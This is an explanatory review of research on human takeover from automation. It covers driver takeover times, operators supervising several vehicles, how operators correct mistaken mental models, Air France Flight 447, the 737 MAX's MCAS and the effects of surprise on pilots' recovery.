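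Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers regain control better when they expect the automation to switch off. But they compared only the first handover in each drive, before drivers had experienced that drive's regular six-minute pattern. They also compared drivers who could have been watching the road with drivers who had just spent ten seconds looking elsewhere. Attention could explain the difference at least as well as expectation.

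Drivers in the experiment faced no emergency and had little reason to hurry, so the results don't show that every driver needs 40 seconds' warning. A driver can also make an emergency stop in a straight line without perfectly settled steering. The 40-second figure matters more for a driver who has to merge or swerve soon after taking the wheel.

The largest collection of takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only visually or not at all. Drivers who were holding a device or doing another visual task took longer. Age had no consistent effect.

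The meta-analysis *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* compares average times, but the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The meta-analysis also reports that the average and the spread were highly correlated, so conditions that slowed drivers tended to make their times more variable.

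This makes it risky for a designer to add a fixed safety margin to the average. Suppose drivers take an average of 3 seconds in one condition, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and 6 seconds in another, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If the times are normally distributed and the designer allows 2 seconds more than the average, about 2 per cent of drivers will be too late in the first condition and about 16 per cent in the second.

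Drivers given more time to take over generally took longer to resume control but performed better, according to the 2019 meta-analysis cited in Liang's (2025) systematic review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They may have used the extra time to look around. If a carmaker tried only to shorten takeover times, drivers could therefore take the wheel before they understand the traffic.

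*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without urgency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Twenty-six drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They took substantially longer than drivers in earlier published studies, and longer still when they had been reading. Most of those earlier studies used urgent situations, so their times show how quickly drivers can take over under pressure and may be a poor guide to how long drivers take when they can set their own pace.

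How soon people take over and how well they drive afterwards seem to depend on partly different factors. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of experiments and models, found that the time budget, repeated exposure to takeovers, silent failures and handheld tasks influenced both. Fatigue, alcohol, trust and the level of automation, among other factors, influenced control after the takeover, but the review does not list them as influences on takeover time. A tired driver might take the wheel as promptly as a rested one and then drive worse. The review also lists the type of takeover request only as an influence on later control, whereas the review by Zhang and colleagues found that it affected takeover time too.

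### Supervising several vehicles

A person who supervises several unmanned vehicles may have to work out again what is happening each time one of them needs help. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) describes some measures that researchers use to estimate fan-out, the largest number of vehicles that one operator can control effectively. Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator has to work with it to restore or maintain its performance.

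For example, suppose each drone can work alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention. In the simplest case, the operator can look after six drones in rotation, because each one's turn comes round every six minutes. But if the operator needs a minute to get oriented before helping each drone, every turn takes two minutes, and a six-minute rotation has room for only three. The general formula for this simple case is

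vehicles = (neglect time + interaction time) / (orientation time + interaction time)

| Orientation time before each intervention | Vehicles one operator can serve |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 30 seconds | 4 |
| 1 minute | 3 |
| 2 minutes | 2 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because real vehicles do not need help at regular intervals. Two may need it at once, and one then has to wait in a degraded state, perhaps circling or standing still.

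A vehicle may also wait because the operator does not know that it needs attention, which Cummings and colleagues treat as a separate kind of waiting caused by lost situation awareness. For example, a drone might finish its search area and circle for two minutes while the operator, who has nothing urgent to do, watches another screen. If every cycle consisted of five minutes of searching, two of circling and one of operator attention, the drone would waste a quarter of its time.

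The operator was not too busy to help, so more free time would not necessarily solve this. Adding vehicles is likely to make it worse, because the operator can check each one less often. A longer wait may also leave a bigger problem to sort out, which lengthens the interaction and delays the other vehicles. An organization that counts only hands-on time will therefore assign too many vehicles to each person.

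It is hard to measure how much of the delay comes from getting oriented. Crandall and colleagues recorded switching time, the interval between the end of one interaction and the start of the next. This consists of the time the operator needs to get oriented and choose a vehicle, plus time spent on ordinary monitoring when no vehicle needs help. They did not separate the two because that would require knowing what the operator intended.

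Published limits on how many vehicles one operator can supervise vary with the task. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people could control up to 16 missiles before their performance deteriorated. Studies of air traffic control had found a similar limit of 17 aircraft. Other researchers found lower limits for unmanned aircraft, and operators could generally supervise fewer vehicles when they had to do more of the work by hand. The limit of 16 applies to normal operation and does not show that someone could take manual control of even two missiles at once.

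### Taking over a ship from the shore

Remote operators of autonomous ships must find out the same facts, usually about a slower vehicle. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, distinguish remote control, in which an operator ashore steers the ship in real time, from remote supervision, in which the operator monitors it and intervenes when necessary. Some supervisors follow the navigational information and decide for themselves whether to take over. Others stay on standby until the system sends a request for help, so they may know much less about the situation when they start.

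Their review finds that unsafe actions by operators are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. The finding comes from mapping the points where operators could go wrong, not from counting accidents or measuring takeover times.

A ship's operator may have minutes to take over, while a driver has seconds, but the operator may need those minutes to learn where nearby vessels are heading, which of them must give way, and what maneuver the ship has already begun. For example, a ship that has turned to pass behind another vessel will look off course to someone who has just taken over. If the new operator steers it back to the planned route, it will head toward the vessel it was avoiding.

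## How do operators correct a wrong picture of the system?

An operator who steers that ship back to its planned route may have read its position and heading correctly. The operator's mistake is thinking the ship has drifted when it is giving way to another vessel. Checking the heading again won't reveal this, because a ship that had drifted might have the same heading.

Some corrections only update a fact. A controller who thought an aircraft was at 30,000 feet sees that it has reached 28,000, and already knows what that means for the traffic below. Replacing a mental model takes more work. Suppose the controller believes that the crew is descending because of a clearance, when the aircraft has lost cabin pressure. Once the controller realises this, they also have to reinterpret the steep descent and the missed radio call.

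Replacing a mental model is harder because people use it to decide which readings to check and how to explain them. An operator who thinks a pump is healthy has little reason to check its temperature, and may blame a high reading on a faulty sensor.

### Fitting data to a frame

In *FOCUS*, a report for the US Army, Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) call a person's working explanation of a situation a frame. In their data/frame model, people fit data into a frame and also fit the frame to the data. One or two early observations suggest a frame, which then guides the search for more data. If those observations mislead, the person may never look for the data that would expose the mistake.

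Part of their evidence was fourteen accounts by colleagues who had got lost while driving. A driver who has taken the wrong road can illustrate the six activities in the model:

| Activity | What the lost driver might do |
|---|---|
| Seeking a frame | Use a church and a bridge to work out which road this is |
| Elaborating it | Predict which village comes next |
| Questioning it | Notice that the river is on the wrong side |
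| Preserving it | Decide that the map is out of date |
| Comparing frames | Ask whether another road would fit the river better |
| Reframing | Accept that this is the other road, and work out which church and bridge those really were |

Operators often have good reason to keep their frame and doubt an observation that conflicts with it, since maps go out of date and sensors fail. But a person can explain away each odd observation separately and never ask whether one different explanation would cover them all. Both pilots of China Airlines Flight 006 concluded that their attitude indicators had failed, but the instruments were correctly showing the plane roll.

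Sieck and colleagues doubt that even experts have a complete mental model of a complex system. They think people keep fragments, such as rules of thumb and local links between cause and effect, and assemble them when needed. An operator may therefore know every fact needed for the right explanation and still fail to put them together in time.

Experts and novices used much the same strategies in these studies, but experts asked better questions. In one scenario, based on a real event in Kosovo, the US Army withdrew the armoured escort from a bus that took Serb students to college. Ridership fell from 60–80 a day to 10. The Army had assumed that the students decided for themselves whether to ride, but their mothers were keeping them at home. Half of the experts asked whether someone else was influencing the decision, compared with 23 per cent of people with field experience, 9 per cent of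 trained novices and 5 per cent of laypeople.

Only three participants suggested that the families were responsible, and field experience had no detectable effect on whether they did. The scenario gave participants no chance to investigate, so even those who asked a good question could not find the answer. They were also reading an account, with no vehicle to control, so the result may not carry over to a cockpit.

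The report also describes a 1993 experiment in which Kevin Dunbar had people investigate how genes control other genes, starting from a wrong hypothesis. None of those who kept looking for evidence to support it found the real mechanism, while those who set out to explain the results that didn't fit tended to find it. But people chose their own goals, so those who switched may have been better reasoners to begin with.

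### Information that does not fit

*Overcoming representational errors in complex environments* (Jones and Endsley, 2000) describes representational errors, in which people misinterpret information because of their current mental model. Jones and Endsley used a realistic air traffic control simulation to test which kinds of information affect situation awareness when someone might be making such an error. They classified information by how it related to the person's schema, an organised set of expectations about the situation.

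Suppose a controller believes that an aircraft is on its way in to land. These examples illustrate the four categories and do not come from the experiment:

| Kind of information | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Bizarre | The pilot reports climbing away from a different airport |
| Irrelevant | The weather changes at an airport far away |
| Unexpected | The aircraft turns away from the runway |
| Expected but absent | The pilot does not call at the usual reporting point |

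Bizarre information affected situation awareness more than irrelevant information did, as Jones and Endsley predicted. They also predicted that unexpected information would have more effect than the absence of something expected, but the results did not support this. The experiment may have failed to detect a real difference, so people may still notice a wrong turn more easily than a missing radio call.

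An obvious contradiction may therefore help an operator abandon a wrong model, but many automation failures begin without one. On Flight 006, the control wheel moved gradually to the left over more than a minute. Jones and Endsley suggest that designers emphasise the types of information that operators are naturally less inclined to respond to.

### How quickly should an operator change their mind?

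Even an operator who never explains away a warning sign may be slow to recognise a failure in a system that has worked well for years. In a hypothetical plant, a controller keeps a tank at a set level. From past experience, the operator estimates a 1 per cent chance that the level sensor has stuck. Four signs might point to a stuck sensor: the pump runs longer than usual, the outflow is low, a valve is open unusually wide, and the tank is warming up. Each sign appears 80 per cent of the time if the sensor has stuck and 20 per cent of the time if it has not, so each is four times as likely when the sensor has stuck.

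The odds of a failure start at 1 to 99, and each sign multiplies them by four. After *n* signs,

probability of failure = 4ⁿ / (4ⁿ + 99)

One sign therefore gives 4/103, or about 4 per cent. The last column below shows what happens if the operator partly explains each sign away and treats it as only twice as likely under failure:

| Signs seen | Probability of failure | Probability if the operator discounts each sign |
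|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% |
| 3 | 39% | 7% |
| 4 | 72% | 14% |

The careful operator needs four signs to conclude that a failure is more likely than not, while an operator who discounts the signs would need seven. If a new sign appeared every minute, the second operator would reach that conclusion three minutes later.

A better service record makes both operators slower to recognise a failure. If the starting probability were 1 in 100,000, even the careful operator would need nine signs. Reliable automation can therefore delay operators who are neither complacent nor reasoning poorly. Operators also have to take account of signs that do not appear. In this example, a missing sign divides the odds by four, so two signs present and one absent leave the probability at 4 per cent.

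All of these figures are based on the assumption that the signs are independent: once the operator knows whether the sensor has stuck, seeing one sign does not make another more or less likely. Real readings often share a cause. A blocked filter, for example, might reduce the outflow and also keep the pump running. If four readings always change together, they count as only one sign, and the probability is 4 per cent instead of 72. An operator facing many alarms therefore has to work out how many separate pieces of evidence they represent.

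The operator also has to know how likely each sign is with and without a failure. An operator can learn from years of normal service how often the pump runs long when nothing is wrong, but needs experience of stuck sensors, or a good analysis of them, to know how often it runs long when a sensor has stuck. An operator who has never seen the failure may guess 40 per cent when the true figure is 80. That guess gives the same result as the last column, so someone who seems to be explaining the evidence away may just not know what the failure looks like.

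The example considers only a stuck sensor and a working one, and the operator knows about both possibilities from the start. If the real problem is a leak the operator hasn't thought of, the calculation can't reveal it, because an explanation that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many signs appear. Reframing often requires adding a new explanation, but the calculation only updates beliefs about those the operator is already considering.

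Operators can check for a failure promptly even if they are slow to believe in one. If missing a stuck sensor would be 100 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, and a check would always find the fault in time, then checking is worthwhile whenever the probability that the sensor is stuck is above 1 per cent, so one sign of a fault is enough to justify it.

### Understanding the automation as well

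A person who runs a process by hand needs a model of the process. A supervisor also needs a model of the automation, including its goal, the data it uses and what would change its behaviour. In mode confusion, the operator thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another. In an automation surprise, the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings reviewed such problems in *Automation Surprises* (1997).

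A surprise can be useful if it comes early enough, because it gives operators a reason to question their picture of the system. Mode confusion is more dangerous when nothing looks odd. If the A320 crew at Strasbourg did enter "33" in the wrong descent mode, the number would have looked right to them.

The BEA, which investigates air accidents in France, describes a system with several such traps in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). In an Airbus A330, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called control laws. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. (In a stall, this angle is so large that the wing loses much of its lift.) If the measured airspeeds disagree too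 much, the computers switch to alternate law, which removes this protection and leaves only a stall warning, so holding the stick back can stall the aircraft.

The flight director can also change mode without a command from the pilot. The crossbars that display its steering commands disappear when the computers have too few valid readings and return about a second after enough readings become valid. They return in modes that hold a heading and a vertical speed, even if they were guiding the pilot to hold an altitude before. A pilot who has not noticed the change might follow the bars into a climb while trying to fly level.

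The flight computers check airspeed readings partly by comparing them with each other, but two matching readings can both be wrong. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s and closely related A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. Crews re-engaged an autopilot in seven of these cases, and in two of the seven the autopilot was using matching but false speeds.

### Air France Flight 447

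On the night of 1 June 2009, an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The copilot in the right seat was flying, and a more experienced copilot in the left seat was monitoring. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure air pressure to calculate airspeed. The BEA reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

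| Time (UTC) | Aircraft | Displays and warnings | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | At 35,000 feet, starts rolling right | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect; left speed display drops from about 275 to 60 knots | Right-seat pilot takes control, steers left and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Climbing | Control law has changed to alternate | Left-seat pilot says they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
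| 2:10:36 | About 37,000 feet, still climbing | Left speed display is valid again, at 223 knots | Left-seat pilot has asked several times for a descent; right-seat pilot has lowered the nose somewhat |
| 2:10:51 | About 37,500 feet | Stall warning starts and lasts 54 seconds | Right-seat pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 2:11:45 | About 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet per minute | All recorded speeds become invalid; stall warning stops | Captain has just returned |
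| About 2:12:17 | Still falling | Speeds become valid; stall warning returns | Right-seat pilot lowers the nose |
| 2:14:28 | Hits the sea | | |

Everyone on board died, although the original fault was brief and the left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. According to the BEA's simulation, a gust started the roll to the right, but the pilot's inputs caused most of the climb. If he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but stayed close to its altitude.

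The stall warning was hard to interpret unless the crew knew how it worked. It depends on the angle of attack, which the A330 did not display to its pilots. It sounded twice for less than a second just after the autopilot disconnected and then stopped, probably because the false speeds had raised the threshold for triggering it. The crew therefore first heard it come and go while other readings were plainly wrong.

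The stall warning later stopped for a different reason. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. Airbus designed it this way to prevent false warnings when there is too little airflow for the sensors. On Flight 447, the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

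A pilot who judged each input by whether the stall warning sounded could have concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and raising it ended one. The pattern had exceptions, since the pilot was raising the nose on two of the ten occasions when the warning came back after 2:11:45. To interpret the warning correctly, the crew had to know that silence could mean the computers were unable to measure a stall.

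The crew's displays also showed a series of messages about lost systems. Many of these messages resulted from the false airspeeds, so they added little to what the speed displays already showed.

### What the crew could have believed

At least three explanations were open to them:

| Explanation | What fitted | What did not fit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed readings are wrong, but the aircraft is flying normally | The readings collapsed within seconds and did not agree | The aircraft climbed steeply and then fell at 10,000 feet per minute | Set a known pitch and thrust, and hold them |
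| The aircraft is flying too fast | An arrow predicting the speed ten seconds ahead probably showed acceleration around the start of the long stall warning | The speeds that had recovered read 223 knots, then 185 | Reduce thrust and avoid diving |
| The aircraft has stalled | The warning lasted 54 seconds, the aircraft shook, and it fell with its nose up and its engines near full power | The warning had already come and gone, and it stopped during the fall | Lower the nose |

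The BEA notes that pilots regard flying too fast as a serious danger, partly because their theory lessons were based on the behaviour of older aircraft. The right-seat pilot applied full thrust when the long warning began, which fits an attempt to escape a stall. About a minute later the thrust levers were at idle, which fits a fear of excessive speed. These motives are guesses based on the thrust settings, and he may have had other reasons.

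AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* points out that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning, the shaking or a stall. They may have failed to notice the warning, or heard it and dismissed it as false. Startle may also have affected their response. A voice recording cannot show which of these happened.

The flight director could have misled the crew too. Its crossbars came back for ten seconds at 2:10:26, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute, and for most of the minute after 2:10:42, with a target of 1,400 feet per minute. A pilot following them would have tried to keep climbing. Under the procedures, crews were supposed to switch the flight director off if they were not going to follow it, but this crew left it on. It is impossible to tell from the recorders whether the pilot was following the bars, and the BEA could only partly reconstruct the speed on the display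 in front of him.

### Where they could have corrected it

The correction would have been easiest at the beginning. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to disconnect the automatic systems and set a suitable pitch and thrust, which keeps the aircraft safe without a reliable speed reading. The crew could have followed it without knowing that ice had caused the fault.

They came close to recovering anyway. The left-seat pilot saw that they were climbing and asked for a descent, and by 2:10:49 the other pilot had lowered the nose to a little above 6 degrees and had the roll under control. They had corrected their picture of the flight path, but nobody on the recording connected the climb with the speed they had lost and the missing stall protection. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began, and the pilot raised the nose when he needed to lower it further.

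At 2:11:37 the left-seat pilot took control, but the right-seat pilot took it back almost at once, and neither announced what he was doing. The captain came in about five seconds later, just before the long stall warning stopped and the speed displays went blank. Someone who has not been defending an explanation may question it more easily, but the captain had to work out the situation from a rapidly falling altitude, a raised nose and two colleagues who did not understand what was happening.

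It is unclear how late the crew could still have saved the aircraft. The BEA's simulation was valid only for conditions covered by flight tests, and it ended at 2:10:54, three seconds into the long warning.

### Judging the crew afterwards

The crew of Flight 447 did not know which of their readings to trust, and their mistake was partly a failure to choose between explanations that each had some support. It can look like a failure to notice the obvious because anyone who reads about the flight today knows that the plane stalled and can easily pick out the evidence.

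*Perspectives on Human Error* describes how inquiries into military air accidents in 1947 blamed pilot error. Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots worked in the cockpit and found systematic factors in how they interpreted their instruments. Replacing one pilot will not solve the problem if many pilots misread the same dial in the same way.

In 2023, a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus over the crash of Flight 447, but in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible", and the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the causal chain behind the pilots' actions. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reported that both companies said they would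 appeal.

The judge also called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", a judgment that is easier to make in hindsight. But the AP found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe before the crash, since at least 2002. The verdict concerns legal responsibility and is not evidence of what the pilots believed. The BEA does not assign blame, and its human-factors group asked whether a different crew would have responded in the same way.

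### The crews who recovered

The thirteen earlier events that the BEA studied give a partial answer. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The longest continuous loss of valid airspeed was 3 minutes 20 seconds, compared with 29 seconds on Flight 447's left display. All thirteen crews kept the aircraft within its safe limits. They generally held altitude to within about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents that followed a stall warning.

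Four of these thirteen crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen had applied the procedure. They still landed safely, so failing to diagnose the fault and follow the procedure does not by itself explain why Flight 447 crashed. The other crews differed mainly in that they held a normal cruising attitude or descended.

A TAM A330 lost reliable airspeed in 2003, and both pilots raised the nose, one by pulling the stick all the way back. The stall warning sounded several times. Each time, they pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The nose reached 13 degrees above the horizon and their handling was rougher than the procedure calls for, but they recovered. Comparing their flight with Flight 447 suggests that the response to the stall warning mattered more than the first wrong input.

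The comparison has its own selection problem, because the BEA included an event among the thirteen only if it had a report from the crew, so every crew in the group had survived. Investigators therefore cannot use these events to estimate how often crews lose control after this failure. The group also leaves out several known cases with too little information, and any that crews handled so easily that they never reported them. To learn what distinguishes crews who recover from those who do not, investigators would need flight recordings from all such events, however they ended.

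## Why is recovery worst when the failure is unfamiliar?

Most of the crews who kept control after losing their airspeed readings held a normal cruising attitude or descended, which kept them safe whether or not they had worked out what was wrong. Many failures have no such default response. Researchers generally, and reasonably, expect people to recover worst from failures they have never encountered, but "unfamiliar" can mean several things, and very few experiments have made a failure less familiar without also making it harder.

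### Rare, unexpected or without a procedure

A failure may be non-routine because it seldom happens, because the operator does not expect it at that moment, or because no procedure fits it. An event can have any one of these properties without the other two:

| Event | Rare | Unexpected at that moment | No procedure fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engine fails on take-off, just after the crew has gone over what to do if one does | Yes | No | No |
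| An autopilot changes mode while the pilot is talking to a controller | No | Yes | No |
| A test pilot takes a prototype into conditions that nobody has tried | No, for a test pilot | No | Yes |

A failure that is rare in service can also be familiar from practice. Most airline pilots never lose an engine on take-off, but they rehearse it repeatedly in the simulator. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* contrasts this with a tyre failure at high speed, which pilots may never have felt or heard before. They still have to decide whether to stop or go, but the performance figures used for that decision are based mainly on engine failure.

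Whether an event is unexpected depends on the person as well as the event. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) points out that a failure can build up slowly and still surprise the crew when they recognise it. It also asks whether all new events are equally novel, since a new event may resemble something the pilot has already dealt with.

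Experimenters often combine these properties. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used events that were rare, unfamiliar or hard to explain immediately to produce strong surprise in pilots. Combining the properties is a sensible way to surprise people, but it makes it hard to tell which one impairs performance.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

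In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen divided human behaviour at work into three levels. Skill-based behaviour consists of practised movements that need little thought, such as holding the wings level. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a sign and carries out the action that goes with it, as when a pilot hears a stall warning and lowers the nose. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person has no ready-made action and must reason from an understanding of the system.

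Suppose a pilot sees that the fuel on board is falling faster than the engines can burn it, and no warning shows the cause. Before choosing which valves to close, the pilot has to picture the tanks, pumps and pipes, think of places the fuel could be going, predict what the gauges would show in each case, and check them. This takes much longer than matching a warning to a checklist, and a mistake at any step can lead to the wrong choice.

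Recovery from an unfamiliar failure depends partly on a good mental model of the system, which supervisors have had little chance to build. Someone who moves fuel between tanks by hand learns how fast each one drains and what happens when a valve opens. When an automatic system does this work, the crew see little of it. Practising the known faults does not necessarily help, because a pilot can learn which checklist goes with which warning without learning why the checklist works.

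Van Paassen and colleagues apply Rasmussen's levels to the automation itself. Their main example is MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX system that trimmed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. The original version followed a simple rule. With the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted, it trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds if the angle of attack was above a threshold, and it repeated this for as long as all three conditions lasted.

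In the crashes of a Lion Air and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, a sensor indicated a high angle of attack from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that a person watching that signal, and knowing what MCAS was for, would have concluded that the sensor had failed. MCAS had no knowledge-based level at which to reach that conclusion. (The pilots could not see the signal, because their instruments did not show the angle of attack.)

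Van Paassen and colleagues describe current automation as working only at the skill and rule levels. If so, a person must take over in any situation the designers did not foresee, and must reason at the knowledge level, which is the slowest and the one people practice least while supervising.

They sort automation failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | A sensor, actuator, power supply or data link fails | A sensor sends a false angle of attack |
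| Design | The automation works as programmed but gets in people's way | A flight-deck door opens automatically when the cabin loses pressure, and blocks a lavatory door |
| Coordination | People cannot see, understand or override what the automation is doing | A car brakes for an obstacle that is not there |
| Systemic | Several automatic functions interact badly | One bad sensor sets off MCAS and a string of other warnings |

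The classes describe what has gone wrong with the automation and do not match the levels at which the operator must respond. If a warning identifies a basic failure, such as a faulty sensor, the operator may need only a practised rule, but if nobody suspects the sensor, the operator may have to reason hard. A badly designed function may be easy to handle if the crew can switch it off. The classes alone are therefore not enough to predict which failures people will handle worst.

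### When conditions are hard for both

Automation tends to disconnect or go wrong in conditions that are also difficult for a person. The ice that disconnected the autopilot on Air France Flight 447 also took away the pilots' airspeed readings.

The faulty sensor on the 737 MAX had a similar double effect. Boeing's designers and test pilots expected crews to respond to an MCAS failure with the existing procedure for runaway trim. But several other functions used the same sensor. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the false signal lowered the captain's altitude reading by more than 200 feet and the speed reading by 13 knots. It also triggered a low-airspeed warning, a message about the feel of the controls, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. When MCAS began moving the trim, the crew had to recognise that the runaway trim procedure applied, but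 they already had several problems to diagnose and more than one checklist to choose from.

This pattern makes takeovers look worse than they would if automation failed at random. Suppose a car's automation disengages once in 1,000 hours of clear weather and once in 10 hours of heavy snow, and snow makes up 5 per cent of driving time. Over 1,000 hours, the car disengages about 0.95 times in clear weather and 5 times in snow, so 84 per cent of takeovers happen in snow. If crashes are more common after takeovers than in ordinary manual driving, some of the difference will be due to the weather.

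The same problem affects the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar failures. Unfamiliar failures often involve odd combinations of faults, which would be hard to sort out even for someone who had seen them before.

### The same emergency in a new form

Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all eighteen responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practised them. When the same emergencies were presented in ways they had not seen in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

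*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the events as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off, and adds that pilots also responded more slowly when surprised. Airline pilots train for all of these events. The pilots' faultless first performance showed that they knew what to do in each case (Rasmussen's "rule"), but they had trouble recognising the cue to do it (his "sign"). Geven likewise notes that ordinary drills give pilots no practice in recognising the various forms an emergency can take.

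The unfamiliar form of an emergency may also be harder to identify, even for a pilot who has seen it before. The experiment therefore supports the claim about unfamiliar failures but does not fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) came closer to separating them. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flight hours, first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly trimmed the nose up.

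The experimenters told the pilots that one stall would happen as they crossed a landmark. Before the other, they said that the next part of the session was about sensory illusions and asked the pilots to climb at the landmark. That stall came about five seconds before the landmark, while the pilots were looking down at a sickness scale beside the throttles. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first. On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 for the stall they expected and 8.4 for the other.

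| Step in the recovery | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall | Pilots who met it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push far enough, and do not pull up too soon | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of these standards when surprised, six met the same number, and none met more. If surprise made no difference, all fourteen would differ in the same direction only about once in 8,000 tries. When surprised, the pilots also took 4.1 seconds to respond instead of 2.0 and lost about 190 feet more altitude. They all still recovered safely, and the recovery took no longer once they had begun it.

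Part of the delay was probably the time the pilots needed to look up from the sickness scale. Reacting late could also have made the rest of the recovery harder. The aircraft would drop a wing if the pilot did not stop the stall, and a pilot who corrected the roll strongly while lowering the nose failed the second standard. The stall was identical when it began, but it may have been worse by the time a surprised pilot reacted.

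These pilots had practised stalls that day, so the experiment separates the effect of surprise from the effects of lacking experience or a procedure. They also seem to have been flying by hand when the stall came. Surprise can therefore harm recovery even when pilots are already in control, not only when they have been supervising automation.

### The first time automation fails

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argues that people respond especially badly to the first automation failure because they do not expect it at all. Sebok and Wickens (2017), in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction*, call automation failures that are both rare and unexpected "black swans." They built models to help designers predict how operators would perform, and tested those predictions.

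One reason is that people look where they expect something to happen. In a model that Wickens describes, the chance that someone will look at a part of the workspace depends on

salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much an area stands out, effort is how hard it is to move the eyes to it, expectancy is how often something happens there, and value is how much it matters to the task. A gauge that sits at the edge of a panel and has not moved in years scores low on expectancy and high on effort, so an operator may rarely check it even if it is important. After one failure, expectancy rises and the operator looks more often. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, compared a model of visual attention with a meta-analysis of cases in which pilots failed to notice unexpected events.

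Wickens reports a study in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. The aid was always right for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into conflict with a third. On this first failure, people resolved fewer conflicts than when the aid was right, but the drop was much smaller for the half who had a display of the aircraft's heights.

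This comparison is between a first failure and correct advice, so it does not show that a first failure is worse than a later one. The controllers also had more to do when the aid was wrong, because they had to reject its advice and find a manoeuvre that avoided both aircraft. Measuring the effect of being first requires comparing the first failure with a similar later one. The 2019 meta-analysis of driving studies provides this kind of evidence. Drivers took over sooner if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

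People learn from a first failure that the automation can fail, and they also get practice in handling a failure. An experimenter could separate these effects by warning one group that a failure was coming without telling them how to handle it. If that group handled their first failure as well as other people handle their second, most of the improvement between first and second failures would come from expecting a failure.

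Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) studied an automation failure that followed a period of reliable operation. Their 36 participants played a payload specialist moving a simulated robotic arm to a target. More automation improved their performance and reduced their workload while it was reliable, but made its failure more damaging.

In Wickens's account of the experiment, participants had several hours of practice and six trials with correct guidance, but the seventh trial used the wrong coordinates. Those working manually just received the wrong figures. The others saw a guidance line that led into a table, and under full automation the arm followed that line unless they intervened. The alarm for nearby hazards also failed.

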